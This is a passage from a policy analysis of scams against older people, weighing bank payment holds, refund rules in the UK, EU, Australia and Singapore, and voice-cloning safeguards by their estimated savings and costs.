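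**Couriers** collect cash or gold in person, so the bank's only chance to prevent the loss is when the victim withdraws or transfers the money. The FBI counted only about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, but they involved losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 each. A victim who buys gold for a courier may pay a genuine dealer by bank transfer. Checking the payee's name would then find nothing wrong, so the bank has to question why an 80-year-old suddenly wants gold. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) also describes a continuing trend of victims of fake officials handing over cash and valuables in person.

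### When the victim won't believe it

Some victims keep paying after their bank, their family and the police have all told them it is a scam. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police order banks to restrict the accounts of someone who refuses to believe the evidence (The Star, *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025*, 2025).

Singapore police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. Police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer likely to pay the scammer. The other two had reached the legal limit of five extensions, so they ended whether or not the victims had changed their minds.

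A person under one of these orders has to apply to the police to withdraw or transfer money, even for daily expenses. Ten of the twelve people affected had applied for that reason, and police approved all ten requests. A member of parliament asked whether banks could allow small payments and regular bills automatically. The minister replied that this would take significant changes to the banks' systems and wasn't a priority. That answer is understandable with 12 people affected, but the inconvenience would be harder to defend if police issued hundreds of orders.

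A dozen orders also can't explain much of the 17.9% fall in Singapore's losses, to S$410.6 million, in the first half of 2026. Earlier and gentler interventions reach far more people. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of cases in that period, and police say they and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in further losses by contacting victims at various stages of a scam.

### After the money has gone

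If a victim reports a bank transfer quickly, the FBI's recovery team can ask the receiving bank to freeze it. If the money has moved to a second account and someone has supplied the details, the team tries to follow it there too. In 2025 the team took up 642 cases for people over 60 and froze about half of the money at stake, compared with 58% across all ages.

A success rate of one half applies only to a small, favourable group of cases. The 642 cases are about one in 310 of the complaints older people filed, and the money frozen is 0.4% of what they reported losing. The average case involved about $102,000. Tech-support and account-takeover scams made up 360 of the cases, business email and property fraud 104, and investment fraud 64, which leaves at most 114 for everything else, including impersonation of relatives. The team can't freeze gift cards or cash, and frozen money still has to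 be returned to the victim.

Singapore's police froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, 24% of the losses reported in that period. The equivalent American figure for 2025, across all ages, is about 3%. The comparison is rough, since some of the money frozen in Singapore may come from earlier scams. One likely reason for the gap is that cryptocurrency made up 16% of losses in Singapore but featured in complaints behind more than half of American losses. A single police force dealing with a few large banks can also move faster than a national bureau dealing with thousands.

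Another approach is to find victims who are still paying and warn them. Operation Level Up, run by the FBI with help from the US Secret Service, does this for cryptocurrency investment fraud. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom didn't know they were being defrauded. Most therefore had no reason to come forward, which is a strong argument against relying on victims to do so. Agents stopped one victim from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings, and another from selling a house to invest $500,000. They also referred 38 people for suicide intervention, so an agency that notifies victims needs to have help ready.

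The FBI estimates that the notifications saved victims $225.9 million in 2025, or about $60,000 each. Fintech News Singapore reports that a police project in Singapore texted more than 14,200 people whom banks had flagged as possible victims in the first half of 2025, and helped avert S$145 million in losses. That is about S$10,000 each. Neither programme had a control group, so both totals depend on a guess about how much more people would have sent. An agent who knows the details of a victim's case may be more persuasive than the letters in the postal trial, but some victims would have stopped paying anyway because they ran out of money or grew suspicious.

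A genuine call from the FBI about money lost to a scam also sounds just like a scam. In 2025, people over 60 filed 2,529 complaints about fraudsters who offered to recover lost money. They reported losses of $540.5 million, though that total may include losses from the original scam. Calling the FBI back works here too, and a genuine agent should encourage it.

### Delay, coaching and age

Slowing or questioning payments also affects people who are not being defrauded. In the earlier example, where one flagged payment in 150 is a scam, a one-day hold on every flagged payment would delay 149 honest payments for each scam it held, including some house deposits and wages. Banks can show warnings widely because customers can ignore them in two seconds, but a hold needs much stronger grounds. Frontier Economics concluded that tighter controls in Britain had increased friction in some cases, with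 limited evidence so far of serious wider harm to consumers or businesses.

The drawbacks are easier to see for the few people who experience a long hold. Gao, DeLiema and Bindra (2026), in *Financial Protection Versus Self-Determination*, analysed 12 interviews with victims, or people acting for them. The victims were 75 on average and had lost an average of $52,690. Most understood that the hold was there to protect them, but some felt that it infringed their financial independence, many didn't know what it was for or how long it would last, and some had trouble paying bills. The sample is tiny and entirely white, but firms can easily address the last two complaints by explaining the hold in writing and leaving enough money available for rent and groceries.

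Questioning a payment can also fail when the criminal has coached the victim on what to say. The bank may then treat the rehearsed answers as proof that it did its job. This is another reason to prefer evidence that the customer can't make up on the spot, or a conversation with someone the criminal hasn't spoken to.

Whether age should trigger extra checks is harder to settle. Pamela Teaster, who directs the Virginia Tech centre, told KFF Health News that banks used to reason that "an adult has the capacity to make poor choices" and let older customers make them. Opinion has since moved towards protection. The argument for checking by age is that older victims lose nearly twice the average for all ages, according to the FBI's 2025 data, and have less time to earn the money back.

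Age is a poor guide to who is being defrauded at a given moment. People over 60 accounted for about 37% of the losses reported to the FBI, so checks aimed only at them would miss most of those losses. In Singapore, 64% of victims in the first half of 2026 were under 50. Most people over 60 manage their money well, and a 66-year-old engineer could fairly object to having to justify a car purchase that nobody would question at 59.

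A change in a customer's behaviour is a better reason to question a payment than the customer's age. Someone who has never sent a wire and now wants to send three in an afternoon should be questioned at any age. Checking for such changes also catches some of the people age checks are meant to protect, because money trouble can be an early sign of dementia. A 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, cited by KFF Health News, found that missed payments and falling credit scores became more likely in the five years before a diagnosis.

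Age is easier to defend as a basis for deciding when to offer help. A bank can invite every customer to name a trusted contact and set a limit, then repeat the invitation at retirement, while the customer can still choose whom the bank should call.

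## Does making banks refund victims reduce fraud?

Making banks refund victims probably reduces fraud on the payments covered. Britain has required payment firms to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud since October 2024, and in the first year losses on the transfers covered were about 21% lower than in 2023. But other anti-fraud measures started in the same month, there was no control group, and the total amount British victims claim has since risen. The rule also does little about many family-emergency scams, because it doesn't cover cash, gift cards or money sent abroad.

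### What a victim can claim

A victim reports the scam to their own bank, which normally has five business days to pay the refund and then collects half of it from the firm that received the money. The bank can pause this deadline if it needs more information, but it has to decide within 35 business days. The rule covers Faster Payments transfers between UK accounts. The Bank of England applies similar rules to CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments, where victims report fewer than 200 scams a year.

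Firms can deduct an excess of up to £100 from each refund, and they don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator first proposed a cap of £415,000 and forecast that lowering it would reduce refunds by £30 million a year. Frontier Economics found a much smaller effect in the first year, when only 108 of about 157,000 claims exceeded £85,000 and victims missed out on £4.9 million that the higher cap would have covered. That amount may grow, because large investment scams take a long time to come to light.

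A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent in failing to consider clear warnings, report the scam promptly (and within 13 months of the last payment), answer reasonable questions about the claim, or agree to a police report if the bank asks for one. Neither this standard of caution nor the excess applies to a vulnerable customer whose circumstances affected their ability to protect themselves. Old age alone doesn't make someone vulnerable, but dementia or a recent bereavement could. Firms judge vulnerability very differently, with one classing 2% of its claims as coming from vulnerable customers and another 38%. The average was 17%.

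The rule does not cover card payments, cash, international transfers, payments to crypto exchanges or transfers between two accounts at the same firm. It also does not cover transfers to another account in the victim's own name, unless someone else controlled that account, or disputes with genuine traders over bad goods or services.

Suppose a 78-year-old in Leeds hears what sounds like her grandson crying on the phone and sends £5,000 to someone posing as his lawyer. If the money goes to a British bank account, she should get back at least £4,900, with her bank and the recipient's bank each paying about half. If she withdraws the money and hands it to a courier, the rule doesn't cover her loss. It wouldn't have covered the Martinez couple's loss either, because all their money went out as cash transfers.

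### Why paying should change what a bank does

Britain had a voluntary refund code from May 2019, and by 2022 its members handled about 90% of the relevant payments. Under the code, the sending bank paid for refunds, and the bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. The table shows roughly what £1 lost to an eligible scam costs each firm.

| Type of firm | Sending, before | Sending, now | Receiving, before | Receiving, now |
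|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the old code | 64p | 50p | about 0 | 50p |
| Other firms | 16p | 50p | about 0 | 50p |

The "before" figures are average refund rates and include some losses that the current rule would exclude. The "now" figures are calculated without the excess or the cap.

Suppose a fraud control costs £1 million a year and stops customers from sending criminals £4 million. Under the old system, it would have saved a firm outside the code £640,000 in refunds, so the firm had no commercial reason to buy it. Now it would save that firm £2 million. A member of the code would buy it under either system, though the member now gains slightly less because the receiving bank shares the cost of refunds.

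The rule changes more for the bank that receives the stolen money. Scammers need an account to receive a bank transfer, and often use one belonging to a mule, someone whose account is used to move stolen money. Before the rule, a bank that opened accounts for mules too easily lost little when one of them received the savings of another bank's customer. In 2023, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much stolen money, relative to all their payments, as the firms with the lowest.

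Firms' accounts fit this reasoning. One firm outside the code told Frontier Economics that its forecast refund bill had prompted a review led by the chief executive. The firm then added machine-learning models, payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below the forecast. Former members of the code more often said the rule had sped up work they already planned. One large bank increased its fraud-prevention staffing by 42% and said it now detects 53% of scam money before the payment completes, but it had started that investment in 2021.

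### The first-year evaluation

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the policy, and the consultancy published its findings in July 2026. It used monthly figures from firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, and counted each scam in the month when the victim paid. In simplified form, its model is

losses in a month = baseline + *β*₁ × *TRANSITION* + *β*₂ × *POST* + summer effects

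The baseline is the average month from April to December 2023. *TRANSITION* is 1 from January to September 2024, when firms knew the rule was coming and may already have been preparing, and 0 otherwise. *POST* is 1 from October 2024 onwards. The summer effects account for the peak in losses every summer. The estimated change after the rule began, *β*₂, is −£6.1 million a month (a 21% fall), which adds up to £73 million over twelve months.

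The estimated monthly fall is between £5.5 million and £7.7 million in other reasonable versions of the model, so the result doesn't depend much on how the consultancy set the model up, and other measures fell too.

| Faster Payments scams | April–December 2023 | October 2024–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Average scam payment | £779 | £749 |

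Victims don't report every scam immediately, and the firms supplied their data in December 2025, so recent scams had less time to be reported. To make the comparison fair, the evaluation counted only the value of scams that victims reported within six months, which made up about 80% of reported losses in 2023. It therefore includes few investment scams, which may take 18 months on average to report.

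The policy also led firms to spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Their total refund bill didn't change, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

Together, two adjustments almost cancel that benefit. The consultancy added £18 million on the assumption that scams that take longer to come to light had fallen as much as the others. It then subtracted £39 million, the rise in consumers' losses on international transfers, in case the rule had caused the whole rise by pushing fraud abroad. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

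The £18 million figure looks optimistic. Frontier Economics argues that firms have at least as much reason to stop slow scams because these scams involve larger sums. But a victim who takes 18 months to realise they were scammed may miss the 13-month deadline, and then neither bank has to refund them.

The evaluation didn't estimate the cost of delays to honest payments because firms supplied no comparable data on how many payments they held. The regulator had earlier estimated that cost at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting it from the £17 million to £29 million gives anything from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million. The evaluation also didn't put a value on avoiding distress, though it estimates there were 34,800 fewer scams a year. If avoiding the distress of one scam is worth £1,000, that adds nearly £35 million, which is more than any of the adjustments above except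 the displacement of fraud abroad. Whether the policy passes a cost-benefit test therefore depends largely on the value of avoiding distress, which nobody has measured.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule gave the firms with the highest fraud rates the most reason to improve, and the pattern across firms is the best evidence that it reduced fraud. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. The five firms with the highest rates of outgoing fraud cut them by between 43% and 88%.

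However, extreme results tend to move back towards the average. A firm that had a very bad 2023 because one gang found a weakness in its sign-up process would probably have done better in 2025 under any rules. A 25-fold gap between firms is too large to be mostly bad luck, but the weakest firms also had the most room to improve for other reasons, including pressure from supervisors.

The timing doesn't show whether the refund requirement reduced fraud, because in October 2024 the law allowing longer payment holds also took effect and more firms had to start checking payees' names. Frontier Economics plays down the name check because the biggest banks, which handle about 90% of payments, already had it. But fraud generally fell most at firms outside the old code, and many of those had probably only just started checking names.

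The British rule took effect for every firm on the same day, so there is no control group like the one the staggered American hold laws provided. The difference between the months before and after the rule is far too large to be chance, but that doesn't show that the rule caused it.

The headline figure of £73 million is also based on the assumption that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. Frontier Economics thinks fraud would have grown, partly because AI gives criminals better tools. If so, the figure is an underestimate. Such growth is plausible, but APP losses had already fallen by about 5% between 2022 and 2023, before refunds became compulsory.

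Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Consumers' losses on international transfers were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. Scams using transfers between accounts at the same firm rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, though most involved small sums. Losses through crypto exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule and have dipped slightly since. Many firms include these crypto losses in their APP totals, so they mostly don't need subtracting again.

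People in the industry told the consultancy that criminals had also shifted towards cash withdrawals. This is the most worrying possibility for older victims, because cash handed to a courier isn't counted in any APP total.

### Impersonation scams

Impersonation made up 28% of APP losses in April 2023, almost as much as investment fraud at 29%. When the evaluation counted scams by date of payment, impersonation was one of the types that clearly fell over the following two and a half years.

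Figures that count scams by the date of the claim also fell. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reported that impersonation losses fell 12% in 2025 and cases 11%. Its description of the category mentions banks, the police and other organisations, but not relatives, so these figures are only an indirect guide to family-emergency scams.

The decline began four years before the refund rule, so refunds can't have started it, though they may have helped to continue it. Impersonation, invoice and chief-executive fraud together made up more than half of APP losses in 2020 and now make up less than a quarter, Payment Expert (2026) reported. Take Five (2025), itself a bank-funded public education campaign, gives some of the credit to public education.

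One bank may have reduced impersonation fraud by adding a live indicator to its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them, along with new rules for spotting payments typical of these scams. Reports of bank impersonation there have since fallen by more than 70%. This is weak evidence, because the figures are one bank's own and some of the criminals may have started posing as other banks. The indicator lets customers verify a call without hanging up and calling back, but no bank can offer an equivalent for calls that appear to come from a relative.

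### Why the banks' totals went up

UK Finance's total for APP fraud losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

The two sets of figures differ mainly in how they date a scam. UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim paid. Suppose criminals took £10 million a month through fake investments before the rule and £8 million a month afterwards, and every victim needed 18 months to notice. Claims would stay at £10 million a month for 18 months after the fraud fell.

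Investment fraud was the largest part of the 2025 total at £221.5 million, up 40%, so much of the rise could come from scams that began before October 2024. UK Finance's total also includes business victims and international payments, which the evaluation's headline figure excludes.

The date explains less than the regulator and the consultancy suggest, though. When Frontier Economics arranged its data by date of claim, the total was 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's total *without* investment scams rose by 21% over the same period. The two datasets agree, as the consultancy points out, but this also means that claims for quicker scams went up, and an 18-month delay can't account for those.

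The likeliest explanation is that fraud dropped around the start of the rule and then began to climb again. Monthly scam payments reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the highest month of 2023, mostly because of fake job offers and cheap online purchases that never arrived. An average over the first twelve months would hide a rise towards the end. Other possible explanations are late claims, since romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed, and customers now reporting bad purchases as scams.

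UK Finance (2026) responded to the evaluation by arguing that figures dated by payment give an incomplete picture and that refunds are not stopping fraud. It is right that those figures miss some scams, but its own figures are no better for judging the rule, because a rise in closed claims can reflect crimes that took place before the rule existed. Both sides also have an interest in the result, since the regulator designed the policy and the banks pay for it.

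The regulator's dashboard avoids part of the problem because it counts only payments made since the rule began. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total so far (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Some growth in refunds is inevitable as scams from earlier in the period come to light. There were 58,400 eligible claims that quarter, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025, so the number looks level rather than falling.

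Better evidence should be available from about March 2027, 18 months after the end of the evaluation's first year. If investment scams from that year still look rare by then, the fall was real and larger than £73 million. If late claims fill the gap, most of the benefit came from quicker scams. The totals dated by claim will also help. Old investment scams can explain much of the rise in those totals up to early 2026, but if they are still growing in 2027, the first-year fall didn't last.

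### Do victims get 65%, 88% or 97% back?

All three refund rates are in use, and they measure different things.

| Refund rate | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, up from 54% before the rule | All confirmed APP losses over Faster Payments, including many that the rule doesn't cover | January–September 2025 |
| 88% | Money lost in claims that firms accepted as eligible | October 2024–March 2026 |
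| 97% | Claims in scope, with no method given | Not stated |

The 65% rate is the best guide for someone who has just lost money and doesn't know whether the rule applies. UK Finance reports almost the same rate for personal accounts in 2025, when £320 million of the £500 million lost was returned.

The 88% rate starts from claims that have already passed the eligibility test. It is below 100% partly because the calculation counts the excess and anything above the cap as money lost. (The dashboard gives the refunds behind it as £316 million over 18 months. That happens to match UK Finance's figure for losses in the first half of 2026, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

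The Payment Systems Regulator gave the 97% figure in a news release about the evaluation, without explaining how it calculated it. The figure may be the share of the money that firms were required to refund, and a rough calculation supports this. If firms kept back £100 on about 60% of the 157,000 claims in the first year, that would be £9.4 million, or around 5% of the money in those claims. Unrefunded losses above the cap add nearly 3%. Adding both to 88% gives about 96%.

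These rates exclude victims who never ask for a refund. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed, and 51% of recent victims had tried to get their money back. Those who hadn't tried most often didn't realise it was possible. Firms found about 69% of claims eligible, so perhaps one victim in three ends up with a refund under the rule. A relative who knows about the rule could help an older victim who is too ashamed to call the bank.

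How much victims get back also depends on their bank. Former members of the voluntary code refund 73% of losses on average and other firms 35%, with individual firms ranging from 21% to 94%. Some of the gap comes from differences in record-keeping and in how many of a firm's customers lose money through crypto. But one firm rejected 28% of its claims by value for lack of care, while most large firms rejected almost none for this reason.

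### Do refunds make people careless?

Critics of the rule worry that customers who expect a refund will stop checking whom they pay. The regulator's main evidence against this is weak. Firms reject only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the rate fell to 2% in early 2026, but they can reject a claim on these grounds only if the customer was grossly negligent. One bank said the bar was so high that it had never refused anyone. The rate could therefore be low even if customers had become careless, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

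In a January 2025 survey, three-quarters of consumers hadn't heard of the rule, and people can't rely on a refund they don't know about. That could change as more people receive refunds. In the same survey, 53% of people who had been refunded before were confident of getting another refund, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims. Repeat claims have become more common, but the increase started before the rule and doesn't seem to have sped up since.

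The worry that refunds make people careless is more reasonable for some scams than others. One firm gave the consultancy the example of someone who suspects a scam when buying trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace but pays anyway because the bank will cover it. Purchase scams became over 10% more frequent after the rule began, although online shopping also grew. The £100 excess is meant to discourage this behaviour, and it is a much larger share of a £150 purchase than of a £5,000 bail payment.

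Refunds probably have very little effect on how carefully people respond to a family-emergency call. A grandmother who believes that her grandson is in a police cell doesn't suspect a scam, so she isn't sending money on the assumption that the bank will refund it. The same is true of a customer who believes a fake bank official's warning that their savings are at risk.

Some customers also make false claims. Firms reject 0.5% of claims by value because the customer made up the scam. Suspected false claims rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter after the rule began, but all of the increase came from medium-sized and large firms outside the old code. A false claim is hard to prove in five days, so the true number is probably higher than the confirmed one.

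The rule has also led banks to watch older customers more closely. One firm told the consultancy that it concentrates its checks on customers likely to fall for scams, including "the elderly with a lot of balance in their account". The firm's motive is partly financial, and the effect on a customer is the same as with any age-based check. A refund also doesn't undo the experience of being scammed. Only 15% of victims in the regulator's survey said the scam had no long-term effect on them.

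### Phone companies and platforms pay nothing

In Britain the two payment firms share the cost of a refund, while the phone company that carried the call and the website that ran the advertisement pay none of it. About 12% of APP cases start with a phone call or text, but they account for 31% of the losses. Another 69% of cases start on online platforms and account for 30% of the losses. The average scam that starts with a call or text therefore costs about six times as much as one that starts online.

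UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for Ofcom, which regulates both telecoms and online safety, to impose tougher fraud-prevention duties, with the heaviest on the largest platforms. Banks would gain if other companies shared the cost of fraud, but the argument about incentives is still sound because it is the same one that justified charging the receiving bank.

The Payment Systems Regulator has so far proposed requiring annual data about the platforms and services that fraudsters use, and its roadmap (2026) schedules a formal consultation on this for December 2026. The consultation is also due to cover claims that firms can't settle within 35 business days, and it may lead to clearer guidance on the standard of caution, disputes with traders and transfers between a customer's own accounts. The regulator said it would discuss the 13-month deadline with the industry first.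 It plans to publish its decisions in May 2027 and make any changes within the following six months.

### Refund rules in other countries

The table compares what a victim could expect after sending a bank transfer to a scammer. It excludes transfers that a criminal makes after breaking into the account.

| Place | Caller poses as a grandson's lawyer | Caller poses as the victim's bank | Can phone companies or platforms owe money? |
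|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Refund, less up to £100 | Refund, less up to £100 | No |
| US | Usually nothing | Usually nothing by law, but some payment networks refund | Not under the refund rules |
| EU, under rules agreed in 2025 | Refund only if the payment firm failed in its fraud-prevention duties | Full refund, if the victim tells the bank and the police | Platforms can, if they ignored a warning about the fraud |
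| Australia | Compensation only if a firm broke its duties | Compensation only if a firm broke its duties | Yes, both |
| Singapore | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Phone companies can, for some phishing losses |

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally covers only unauthorised transfers, so it usually doesn't help people who were tricked into sending money themselves. Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, has required its members to refund victims of some impostor scams since 2023, but that is a private rule that the network can change. Phone companies don't have to compensate victims when a scam call gets through.

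European Union negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation, which won't apply before 2027. It gives people a right to a refund when a criminal poses as their own bank or payment firm, but not when the criminal uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative. However, a payment firm that hasn't put the required fraud checks in place can be liable for the loss, whoever the caller claimed to be. The regulation also lets a bank recover the money from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up, which goes further than anything in the British system.

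Australia chose to impose duties on companies rather than require automatic refunds. Its Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, lets the government require whole industries to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million for the worst failures. The government plans to start with banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Victims can seek compensation from any of these companies that broke its duties. This spreads responsibility more widely than the British rule does. Unlike in Britain, though, victims must show that a company did something wrong to get their money back, which is hard for an older person who remembers only a phone call.

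Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets a fixed order for who bears a loss. The bank pays if it failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending instant transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in one of its own, such as filtering scam texts, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers thefts that follow from a fake website or message, but not payments that victims make themselves, which is how most scam victims in Singapore lose money.

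Victims in Singapore have no general right to a refund, yet losses there fell in the first half of 2026 by about the same proportion as British losses did in the first year of the refund rule. Singapore had other measures in place at the time, including stronger police powers, so the comparison can't show what refunds achieve. But it makes it harder to assume that the British fall came mainly from refunds.

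## How do the options compare, and who should carry the cost?

Payment safeguards would probably save older people much more money than safeguards on voice cloning, because most of the scams that take their money don't need a cloned voice. The gap would be smaller if payment safeguards work less well than they seem to in Britain, and for family-emergency scams alone, safeguards on voice cloning would save more. No single party should carry the whole cost. Banks should probably refund victims first, then recover part of the money from any phone company or platform that failed in a specific duty. Cloning companies should have to check that the person whose voice is being cloned has consented, whether or not anyone can trace a loss to them.

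### One formula for every safeguard

The money a safeguard saves in a year is the product of five numbers:

loss avoided = total loss × coverage × share in place × share stopped × share not displaced

| Factor | Meaning | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | What victims lose in a year | Only what they report, $7.7 billion for Americans over 60 in 2025 |
| Coverage | Share of the loss that the safeguard could affect if it worked perfectly | Partly, since complaints record how people paid but can't confirm a cloned voice |
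| Share in place | Share of those cases in which the safeguard is operating | Rarely, and nobody knows how many families have a code word |
| Share stopped | Share of the loss it prevents where it is operating | For a few payment measures and one mail campaign |
| Share not displaced | Share of the prevented loss that doesn't come back by another route | No, though British data on transfers abroad give a rough idea |

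Because the factors multiply, one very small factor makes the result small. For example, a watermark that survived every phone call would prevent no losses as long as no phone checks for it.

Published results often combine several factors. The 21% fall in British losses covers transfers at both strict and lax firms, so it already reflects how widely the measures were adopted as well as how much fraud they stopped. Multiplying it by an adoption rate would count adoption twice. The figure also doesn't account for fraud that moved elsewhere.

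Two safeguards against the same losses save less together than the sum of what each would save alone. If a payment measure and call-backs would each stop 10% of the same losses, together they would stop 19%, because the second would stop 10% of the 90% that the first lets through.

### A break-even calculation

Older Americans reported losing $1.45 billion to tech-support and government-impersonation scams in 2025. Suppose a payment measure reaches half of that money, which is roughly the share lost in cases that don't mention cryptocurrency. In FBI data for all ages, complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 57% of tech-support losses and 35% of government-impersonation losses, or about half of the two combined. The measure's true reach could be higher, because many victims use a bank account to buy the cryptocurrency, or lower, because some of the other losses are in cash or gift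 cards.

Suppose also that the measure stops 21% of the money it reaches, as in Britain. This is an assumption, because nobody has shown that the refund rule caused the whole British fall or that an American measure would do as well. The measure would then save

$1,454 million × 0.5 × 0.21 ≈ $153 million a year.

A model-level safeguard, such as a consent check, is built into the cloning tool. Suppose it stops half of all fraud that uses a cloned voice. If a share *x* of the same losses comes from such fraud, the safeguard saves $1,454 million × *x* × 0.5, or $153 million when *x* is 21%.

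If the payment measure stops only 10% of what it reaches, it saves $73 million, and the break-even share falls to 10%. That stopping rate is realistic to test because British losses fell by £73 million a year, or 21%, while losses on transfers abroad rose by £39 million. If the refund rule caused that whole rise, the net saving was £34 million, or about 10%.

The true share is probably far below either figure. Complaints that mention AI account for 0.9% of losses to these two kinds of scam. Even if all of those complaints involved a cloned voice, victims who never mentioned AI would have to account for about 22 of every 23 dollars lost to voice clones for the share to reach 21%, and about 10 of every 11 for it to reach 10%.

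Undercounting on that scale is possible, since victims often can't tell that a voice was cloned, but these scammers rarely have a particular person to imitate. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* mentions an exception, in which someone impersonated Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State.

A scammer posing as an official may still use a synthetic voice without cloning anyone's. In letters to voice-cloning companies in April 2026, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) noted that ElevenLabs offers thousands of ready-made voices in dozens of languages. A consent check doesn't cover these voices, because the customer isn't copying anyone. Software that blocks scam scripts could cover them, and it would extend model-level safeguards further than a stricter consent check would.

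### What would reverse the order

The case for model-level safeguards is strongest for scams that clone a relative's voice. If these scams cost older people $22 million a year, a safeguard that prevented half of the losses would save $11 million. A payment measure that prevented 21% of the losses it covered would save less than $5 million, even if it covered all of them.

The next table combines both kinds of scam. It assumes that the payment measure reaches half of the money, that the model-level safeguard stops half of cloned-voice losses, and that 0.9% of the $1.45 billion involves a clone.

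| Losses to cloned relatives | Payment measure stops | Payment measure saves | Model-level safeguard saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million | 21% | $155 million | $18 million |
| $22 million | 10% | $74 million | $18 million |
| $220 million | 21% | $176 million | $117 million |
| $220 million | 10% | $84 million | $117 million |

The model-level safeguard comes out ahead only in the last row, which combines the generous estimate of cloned-voice losses with the weaker payment effect. That result also depends on the safeguard stopping half of all cloned-voice fraud. If strict consent checks stopped only a quarter, as guessed earlier, the saving in that row would drop to $58 million, and callers who switch to actors would reduce it further.

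A safeguard that saves less money can still be worth buying. British payment firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for a £73 million fall in fraud, or 60p to 77p for each pound of fraud avoided. If the rule pushed £39 million of that fraud abroad, the cost rises to between £1.29 and £1.65 per pound. A consent check that saved $18 million and cost the cloning industry $5 million would be better value, at about 28 cents per dollar. Nobody has published the cost of such a check, but comparing a recording with a sentence is cheap.

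### The safeguards side by side

Coverage in this table means the share of older Americans' reported losses, where anyone can estimate it.

| Safeguard and stage | Coverage | Strength of evidence | Who pays | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check, at cloning | A few percent at most, perhaps well under 1% | Tests of whether the checks work, none of losses | Cloning companies | Open-weight models, actors |
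| Watermark, at cloning and during the call | Less than a consent check | Laboratory tests of survival | Developers, and phone companies if they check | Tools that add no mark |
| Voice detector, during the call | As for a consent check | Good on clean audio, weak on phone lines | Handset makers, phone companies | Actors, false alarms |
| Number checks and blocking, before the call | Scams that begin by phone, share unknown | Little on money saved | Phone companies | Rented domestic numbers |
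| Code word, during the call | Fake relatives only | No trials | Families | Panic, forgetting, a good excuse |
| Call-back, during the call | At least a fifth, including fake officials and tech support | No trial of the habit, and short lessons fade | Families | Fear of hanging up |
| Staff questions and holds, at payment | Money that leaves through a bank or broker | Two studies with comparison groups | Banks, brokers | Gift cards, coached answers |
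| Refund requirement, after payment | Domestic bank transfers | A before-and-after comparison without a control group | Payment firms | Cash, transfers abroad |

The best-tested safeguards are payment measures, which act late, when the victim already believes the caller. The evidence for them is stronger partly because banks keep records that researchers can study, whereas nobody records the calls that a code word or a consent check prevented.

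### Whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

The standard principle in the economics of law comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. For harms such as accidents and pollution, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggested putting costs on "the party or activity which can most cheaply avoid them". That party then has a reason to pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm. If it is unclear who that party is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the costs on whoever can most easily make a deal that gets the right party to act.

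They also point out that leaving a loss where it falls is a legal decision like any other. The American rule, which generally leaves a deceived customer with the loss, is one such decision.

The cheapest avoider has to be someone who can avoid the loss in practice. A call-back takes only a minute, but frightened or trusting victims often don't make one. Making victims bear the loss also adds little incentive to check, since nobody wants to pay a ransom for a fake kidnapping.

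The fallback favours putting the cost on banks. They learn of the loss, know which account received the money, and already have rules for settling debts with one another, which is how British firms can split a refund. But a bank can't practically pay every website to remove fake advertisements, or every phone company to check its callers. A legal right to recover money from companies that fail in their duty can give them a reason to do this work without a separate deal with each bank.

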